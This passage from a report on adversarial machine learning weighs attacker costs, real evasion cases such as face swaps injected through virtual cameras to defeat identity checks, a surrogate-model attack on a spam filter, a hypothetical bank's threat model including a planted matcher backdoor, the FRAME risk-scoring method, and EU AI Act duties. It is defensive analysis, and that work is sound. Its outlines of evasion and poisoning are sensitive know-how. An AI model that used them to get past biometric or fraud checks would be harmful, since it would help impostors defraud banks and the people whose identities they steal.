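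The 320-query attack ranked first by the usual measure, the number of queries. Two specialists developed it and submitted their final solution on the last of the 42 days, whereas one person working alone had finished the 608-query attack by day 12. The specialists had waited to see how others did, so the dates don't show exactly how long they worked. The team that used 9,982 queries had apparently automated its attack and may have spent little human effort on it. An attacker who pays for skilled labour but can query freely might well prefer that attack, even though it ranked last.

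Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal business is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than optimising an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

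Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that researchers gave little attention to such costs. More than a quarter of the papers did not mention costs, only three gave a figure in dollars, and none measured human effort. Most (89%) considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five included experiments on a real system.

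They want every threat model to include costs for both sides. The designer weighs the attacker's likely gain against the attacker's expenses, including working time, to judge how likely the attack is. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage to estimate the risk, and decides whether the risk justifies the cost of building and maintaining a defence. In their proactive cycle, Biggio and Roli recommend a countermeasure if the simulated attack does enough damage. With costs included, the designer might ignore a very damaging attack because a cheaper one would serve the attacker just as well.

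The claim that attackers don't use gradients still has supporters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders have no access to the model, can't normally query it and can't change one traffic feature without affecting others. However, it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues to show that real cases are lacking, so it adds technical reasons but no new observations of attackers.

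### Attacks on deployed systems

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems that includes both crimes and tests by researchers. In 2025 Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Only one of the eight was a fraud against a recognition system in use.

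In that case, reported in 2021, criminals defeated the face recognition that a Chinese tax system used to verify people. They took photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software to make the faces seem to respond, and fed the video in through a virtual camera. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS records, they then sent invoices in the victims' names. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million. The criminals needed the victims' photographs and a rough idea of what the check would require, but no knowledge of the classifier.

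A similar attack still worked in a test four years later. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that ATLAS published a case in December 2025 in which staff of the biometrics company iProov got past the liveness checks in a mobile identity check. They used widely available face-swap tools, sent the video through a free broadcasting program, and replaced the phone's camera with a virtual one. Again, the attackers needed the victim's face and identity details rather than access to the model. The test had no real victim, and iProov (2025), which calls the vulnerability critical, sells identity verification.

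Researchers who attacked other products often knew more. Those who attacked Cylance's antivirus software reverse-engineered it and found a list it used to avoid flagging harmless files. When they added text strings from those files to malware, the detector accepted it. Raff and colleagues class this as a white-box attack and point out that the researchers had rediscovered the good word attack on spam filters. Anyone could have done the same, because Cylance sold the product to home users.

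A survey can easily miss this kind of access. Grosse and colleagues asked companies what third parties could reach, but a company may not count a model embedded in its own app as accessible. A 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models did not protect the models at all. The 4.1% figure for white-box evasion is therefore probably too low for software that runs on customers' devices.

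Researchers who attacked a spam filter made by the company Proofpoint had less information. They collected metadata that the filter added to emails, used it to train a copy of the filter, and prepared their attack on the copy. The designer could have made this harder by keeping the metadata out of delivered mail. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the attack didn't affect other parts of Proofpoint's detection system. Facebook's layered defence has the same advantage.

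Ordinary hacking can also give attackers the knowledge they need. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which MITRE testers made a commercial face identification service mistake one person for another. They combined attacks on the classifier with standard intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts. An attacker with a valid account can query a service that is closed to the public, so a company that rules out query-based attacks is also assuming that its passwords are secure.

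The criminals in the tax fraud knew less about the classifier they attacked than most of the researchers in these cases knew about theirs, but they made far more money. One large fraud can't establish how attackers behave in general, but it does show that a technically unsophisticated attack can be worth preventing.

### What the incident counts miss

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The word "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. These counts don't measure how rare the attacks are. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the database relies on public contributions and covers many other harms, including discrimination and misinformation.

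*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, acknowledges that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues found that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents, and proposed a classification scheme to make reports more useful.

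Surveys of companies can miss attacks. The questionnaire in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners whether their AI systems had ever been circumvented, but someone who answers "no" may have failed to notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues also tried to find out how easily their participants would detect one, but had to discard the answers because they clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) claims that attacks happen much more often than many practitioners realise, though it relies on earlier work for this.

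Under-reporting means that sophisticated attacks can't be ruled out, but it doesn't show that they are common. The share of attacks missing from the records probably depends on the kind of harm. A bank that loses money to an impostor will usually hear about it from the victim, while a company may never find out that someone copied its model. Incident counts should therefore be more reliable for fraud than for model stealing, and least reliable for preparations that an attacker has not yet used.

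### Do better tools change the calculation?

An attacker can optimise an attack without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the most successful one, and repeats. This search is less efficient than following a gradient but uses the same basic strategy. A system can therefore be vulnerable to automated guessing even if real attackers don't compute gradients.

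Automation also weakens Berlin's argument about engineering costs. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that optimisation methods can produce adversarial examples automatically and on a large scale. The first attacker has to build the tool, but others may be able to buy or copy it. DroidBreaker, the research software described earlier, already alters Android malware without a specialist editing each app.

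The clearest change is in face verification, where an attacker can now produce a live face swap with ready-made software. In Fintech News Singapore, iProov's chief scientist describes an "explosion" in ways of attacking identity checks, which he attributes to generative AI and cheap tools. Entrust says that injection attacks have grown by about 40% a year, but its chart shows that the rate of suspected attacks jumped in late 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off until 2025. Both can be true if the number of identity checks also grew. Both companies sell identity checks, so neither is a neutral source, and a count of suspected attacks doesn't show what each one cost.

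The cheap tools mostly make simple attacks easier. A face swap through a virtual camera does not require an adversarial example, so the spread of such swaps is a reason to prioritise checking where a video comes from over training the face classifier to resist small pixel changes. There is much less evidence that better tools have made optimised attacks on classifiers common among criminals.

### Security before robustness

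Raff and colleagues consider how likely each attack is and conclude that most companies should improve their general security before they try to make their models robust. They judge white-box attacks impractical in most cases because someone who has broken into a company has easier ways to harm it. An attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, for example, can alter the medical record instead of the scan. They think evasion is realistic when the attacker has partial or no knowledge of the model, but that companies can often deal with it outside the classifier.

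Their recommendations are mostly ordinary security measures. A company can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before it answers queries, have people check a random sample of the system's decisions, and sign each training example together with its label so that later tampering can be detected. For the tax system, they suggest fingerprints or registering in person to receive a cryptographic key. A more robust face classifier would probably have helped less, since the fake video showed the victim's actual face.

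The gain in robustness also has to justify the loss of accuracy. Raff and colleagues calculate that, if all errors are equally harmful and 1% of inputs are attacks, a company with a 95% accurate model should accept a loss of less than one percentage point. They add that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That seems high for adversarial training alone, since Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate per training step is much lower.

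The argument is weakest in its estimates of how often attacks happen. Raff and colleagues base their probabilities on judgement and put the likelihood of poisoning close to zero, partly because an attacker would have to alter a lot of data. The experiments with a few hundred poisoned samples undermine that reason, although Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison data. Random checks can reduce the uncertainty only slightly. If reviewers find no attacks among 1,000 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 attacks a day on a system that receives a million inputs daily.

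Both groups see a use for worst-case research. Apruzzese and colleagues think it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, while companies with limited budgets deal with common threats first. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its other defences, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. Spammers made a similar move when they turned to image spam. Simple tactics are popular now partly because of current defences, so a designer can't assume they will stay popular for the life of her product.

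Raff and colleagues therefore make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because attackers there have more to gain or more resources. In their case studies, they add products that run on customers' own computers, where an attacker can reverse-engineer the model. The malware detector in the earlier example is one of these products, so its designer has good reason to work on robustness early, even if most of the malware she sees next week gets past the detector by much simpler means.

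## How should the threat model decide the design?

Once a designer knows which attackers to take seriously, she has to choose data, features, models and controls with them in mind. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues revised only the performance evaluation stage of the textbook design cycle. They sketched changes to the other stages in about a page and left them for future work.

### The design cycle, stage by stage

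The table combines their sketch with the later research described above. The last row is an addition, because the textbook cycle ends before the system goes into use.

| Stage | Question for the threat model | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Who can add, alter or label samples? | Which sources to accept, how much to take from each, and what to filter out |
| Preprocessing | Can the attacker submit something that the system reads differently from a person or another program? | Which parser and scaling method to use, and what to do when parsing fails |
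| Feature extraction and selection | What would it cost her to change each feature? | Which features to drop, add or make harder to manipulate |
| Model selection | Can she make a few large changes or many small ones, and can she affect training? | The learning algorithm, its settings and any adversarial training |
| Evaluation | What is the strongest attack within her limits? | Whether to release the system or return to an earlier stage |
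| Operation | How often can she try, what does each answer tell her, and who would notice? | Query limits, outputs, monitoring and retraining |

The threat model can reverse a choice between features. Suppose a spam filter has room for one more feature. In archived email, the word "refinance" catches 30% of the spam that the filter currently misses, and a link to a newly registered web domain catches 20%. Ordinary feature selection would favour the word. But a spammer can misspell the word for free, whereas she can avoid the domain feature only by buying domains and waiting to use them until they are no longer new. A designer who expects her to react should pick the domain feature.

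The designer can also make the first feature harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues mention inexact string matching, which would still recognise "che4p" as "cheap". But a filter that tolerates one wrong character would also match "cheat", so the designer has to measure the effect on legitimate mail.

An attacker who can contribute to the archive may influence which features the designer selects, for example by making a feature that would expose her look useless. The designer should therefore filter the data before choosing features. If filtering isn't possible, Biggio and colleagues recommend a learning algorithm that tolerates some contamination, so a weakness at the first stage can determine the choice of algorithm at the fourth.

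They also suggest adding simulated attacks to the training data, as adversarial training does. The designer then needs different attacks for the evaluation.

Some design decisions protect users rather than the system's accuracy. In a hill-climbing attack on a biometric system, the attacker submits a picture, sees how well it matches the stored face, then repeatedly alters the picture and keeps every change that raises the score. She can gradually reconstruct information about the victim's face. A designer whose threat model includes this attack won't show users the matching score, even if it would help them take a better photograph.

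### Opening a bank account by face

A hypothetical bank lets people open accounts from home. The applicant uses the bank's app to photograph an identity document and record a short video of her face. The bank's server checks that the video shows a live person and compares the face with the photograph on the document. If either check fails, the applicant can ask for a video call with a member of staff.

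The bank has several things to protect. Criminals can use an account in someone else's name to borrow money or move stolen funds, which may harm both the bank and the person whose identity they used. The stored faces and documents are valuable to other criminals. The bank also loses customers if the system rejects genuine applicants.

Attackers can exploit the document, the camera, the app on a phone they control, the server's responses, and the video call. The bank bought its face matcher from a supplier, so the supplier's training data is another point of attack. If the bank retrains the matcher on accepted applicants, attackers can also influence it through every fraudulent application that succeeds.

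| | Lone impostor | Fraud group | Contractor at the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Open one account in a victim's name | Open as many accounts as possible | Make the matcher accept anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses |
| Knowledge | What the app shows on the screen | The app's code, and the results of many attempts | The matcher's design, parameters and training data |
| Capability | Holds a photograph, screen or mask in front of an unmodified phone | Injects live face swaps from 50 phones, using hundreds of stolen identities | Adds 300 pictures to the training data before delivery |
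| Test | Try each kind of fake and report each success rate separately | Inject video from modified phones, using testers who know how the app checks the camera | Plant a similar backdoor in a copy of the matcher and see whether the bank's acceptance tests reveal it |
| Main defence | Passive liveness check; few attempts per document | Pictures signed by the phone's hardware; a check of the document's chip | A second matcher from an unrelated supplier, which must also accept the face |
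| Risk left over | A good mask | Stolen passports with working chips; phones that defeat the camera check | The same backdoor in both matchers; mistakes by staff |

The bank should deal with the fraud group first. The tax fraud in China and iProov's test both used face swaps and virtual cameras, while this report has no comparable case of a criminal planting a backdoor in a face matcher. But the contractor could do great damage, and the bank can reduce that risk cheaply when it chooses its suppliers, whereas changing the matcher later would cost more.

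As in the tax fraud, a more robust matcher would help little against the fraud group, and checking the document's chip would help more. The chip holds a copy of the photograph signed by the issuing country, so the group would need the physical document rather than a stolen scan. Applicants whose documents have no chip, or whose phones can't read one, would need another way to prove their identity.

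The knowledge row also affects where the matcher runs. If it ran inside the app, the fraud group could extract it and use its parameters to compute faint changes to the injected video. The bank therefore keeps the matcher on its server and returns only "accepted" or "not accepted". It should still test the matcher against injected video prepared on surrogate models, because the group may obtain a similar matcher elsewhere.

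Fraudsters who fail the automatic check will try the video call, so the testers should also try the same face swaps on the staff who handle those calls. The bank should delay retraining on accepted applicants until victims have had time to complain. Otherwise it would label the group's successful fakes as genuine and train the matcher on them.

None of these measures stops a person who opens an account under her own name and then sells it to criminals, because her face, document and phone are all genuine. The bank has to look for that fraud in how the account is used.

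### What a check is worth

All figures in this example are invented. The bank faces 200 fraudulent attempts a month, of which 10% succeed, and each success costs it €1,000. A new camera check would cut the success rate to 2%. It would also wrongly reject an additional 0.5% of the 50,000 genuine applicants, at a cost of €40 each in lost business and complaints.

| Monthly effect | Fraud success falls to 2% | Attackers adapt and success returns to 6% |
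|---|---|---|
| Frauds prevented | 200 × 8% = 16 | 200 × 4% = 8 |
| Losses avoided | €16,000 | €8,000 |
| Cost of extra rejections | 250 × €40 = €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Net result | €6,000 gained | €2,000 lost |

After the attackers adapt, the check still stops some fraud but costs more than it saves. It breaks even when it prevents ten frauds a month, which here means an attack success rate of 5%. The bank therefore needs to know both the rate at release and how long it will stay below 5%.

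A small test can't settle even the second question. If three of the testers' 150 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 2%, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is slightly above 5%. The bank would need a larger test to be confident that the check pays for itself at all. It would also need testers as persistent as the fraud group, because the confidence limit accounts for chance but not for weak attacks by the testers.

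The check's value also depends on the number of attempts. If the group hears that the bank has become a harder target and halves its attempts to 100 a month, only two frauds succeed each month instead of 20, and the check avoids €18,000 in losses. If other banks improve their checks first, the group may send more attempts to this one. With 300 attempts a month, the check would be profitable even at a success rate of 6%, because it would prevent 12 frauds.

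The bank may also be able to reduce the cost of the extra rejections. Suppose it sends those 250 applicants to the video call, where staff clear all of them for €8 each. The cost falls from €10,000 to €2,000, and the bank has a net gain of €6,000 from the check even after the attackers adapt. This works only if staff also recognise the face swaps that the check catches.

An average cost of €40 does not show who bears it. If the check rejects mostly people with old phones, the same applicants may fail at several banks. The calculation also leaves out harm to victims that the bank does not have to compensate. A bank that counted this harm would accept a higher cost for the same check.

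### How far can a risk score be trusted?

A designer can't run a calculation like this for every attack in the literature, so she must decide which to examine first. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method that ranks attacks automatically, meant for people who know their own system well but have no training in adversarial machine learning.

The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one chosen attacker, such as a customer or employee. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. The owner rates, for example, how easily this attacker could alter inputs through software and how much harm a wrong answer from the system would do.

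FRAME then calculates three quantities for each attack on its list. Feasibility, F, starts as the product of the owner's ratings for all the conditions that the attack requires, so an attack that depends on many conditions tends to score lower. The method puts these products on a logarithmic scale and stretches them to run from 0 to 1. The expected success rate, R, comes from published attacks on similar systems. Impact, I, rises with the number and severity of the harms. The method handles digital and physical versions of an attack separately and then combines them:

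L = F × R, calculated once for each version

L_overall = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

risk = 10 × L_overall × I, up to a maximum of 10

In an invented example, the digital version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.6, so L is 0.48. The physical version has a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.2, so L is 0.10. Combining the two L values gives 1 − 0.52 × 0.90 = 0.532, and with an impact of 0.9 the risk score is about 4.8. Separate rules set the score to zero if an attack can't work at all. For example, an attack that needs confidence scores gets zero if the system returns only decisions.

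Shapira and colleagues applied the method to six real systems. One ranks product reviews for an online shop, and the assumed attacker can post reviews as a buyer. Two evasion attacks ranked highest, with scores of 5.98 and 5.59. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and copying the model scored 2.68. Privacy attacks ranked unexpectedly high for another system, which detects malware in email. The researchers attribute this to the sensitivity of email and to legal requirements.

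To validate the rankings, they showed each system's top five attacks to developers and researchers who worked with it and asked whether these were the most significant risks. The developers and researchers agreed with the rankings. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning then discussed the results as a group and rated their overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average.

This is weak validation because everyone saw FRAME's answer before giving an opinion, and it is easy to agree with a plausible list. The specialists' agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had first ranked the attacks independently. The researchers also didn't compare the scores with real or simulated attacks on the six systems.

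The published success rates are another weak point. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so there is less evidence for other kinds of system. Researchers also choose their own limits on the attacker, and a rate measured under generous limits may overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The questionnaire lacked a question about query volume, which the specialists recommended adding, and that omission would matter a great deal for the invented bank.

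The scores are also relative. Because of the stretching, the most feasible digital attack on any system gets a feasibility of 1, even if it would be difficult in practice. A score of 6 can therefore mean different risks for different systems.

A more serious fault is that the method for updating a score after adding a defence counts the attack's success rate twice. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score, which already includes the success rate without the defence, by the success rate against the defended system. In their example, a success rate of 30% after adversarial training reduces a score of 6.0 to 1.8. If the rate was 60% before, the defence has halved it, and for a purely digital attack the new score should be 3.0. Under their formula, even a useless defence that left the rate at 60% would appear to cut the score to 3.6. A designer should instead recalculate the score with the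 original formula, using the new success rate.

FRAME is most useful as a checklist that may alert an owner to attacks she hadn't considered. She should test the highest-ranked attacks herself and recheck any low-ranked attack whose position depends on a guess. If the bank's staff have never heard of virtual cameras, they may say that nobody can alter the video digitally, and FRAME will rank the most urgent attack near the bottom. The score also leaves out money and the number of attempts, so it can't show whether a defence is worth its cost.

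### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components, use inputs designed to cause mistakes, or target confidentiality.

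The article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. The measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a provider can hardly demonstrate this without a threat model. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't expressly require a figure for accuracy under attack. It leaves measurement methods to future benchmarks, which the Commission is to encourage.

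Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. This rule is about feedback loops rather than attackers, but a bank that retrained its matcher on the samples it had accepted would create such a loop.

These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Annex III* includes remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. *Recital 54* confirms that the exclusion covers checks made only to give someone access to a service, a device or a building. The invented bank's face check, as described, would therefore not be high-risk under the biometric heading, though data protection and banking law still apply to it.

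The recital bases the high-risk status of remote identification on the danger of biased results and discrimination, not on how often criminals attack a system. As a result, Article 15 doesn't cover ordinary face verification, although some of the clearest evidence of real attacks concerns that use. The annex doesn't list ordinary spam filters either.

The bank could lose the exclusion by adding functions. If it compared each applicant with a gallery of known fraudsters, it would be doing more than verifying a claimed identity. That might count as remote identification, depending partly on whether applicants actively take part, a point the European Commission raises in its example of a face-recognition corridor at a stadium. Software that tried to infer an applicant's emotions, perhaps to detect coercion, would fall under a separate entry in the annex.

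The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain a section on biometrics. The Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) says in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the rules, with practical examples. Designers planning such an addition should check the final version before building it.

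### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
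| High-risk because of the product laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

The third row covers a whole model of product, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the date can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. This could discourage security improvements, because a significant redesign to stop a new attack would make all the duties apply at once. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a classifier on new attacks counts as a significant change. A provider that expects to retrain often would be safer preparing for the full requirements from the start.

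The postponement is partly due to missing standards. Providers who follow the Act's harmonised European standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledges that the standards are late and asks the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. By 2 September 2027, only three months before the first group of duties takes effect, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after release.

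The standards for testing biometrics are more useful for the bank's system. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the lone impostor's fakes, and CEN/TS 18099 covers the fraud group's injected video. The bank should ask its supplier which fakes and injection tools the laboratory used, how many attempts it made with each, and whether the testers knew how the defence worked. The bank and its supplier can use the terms in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to discuss attacks and defences.
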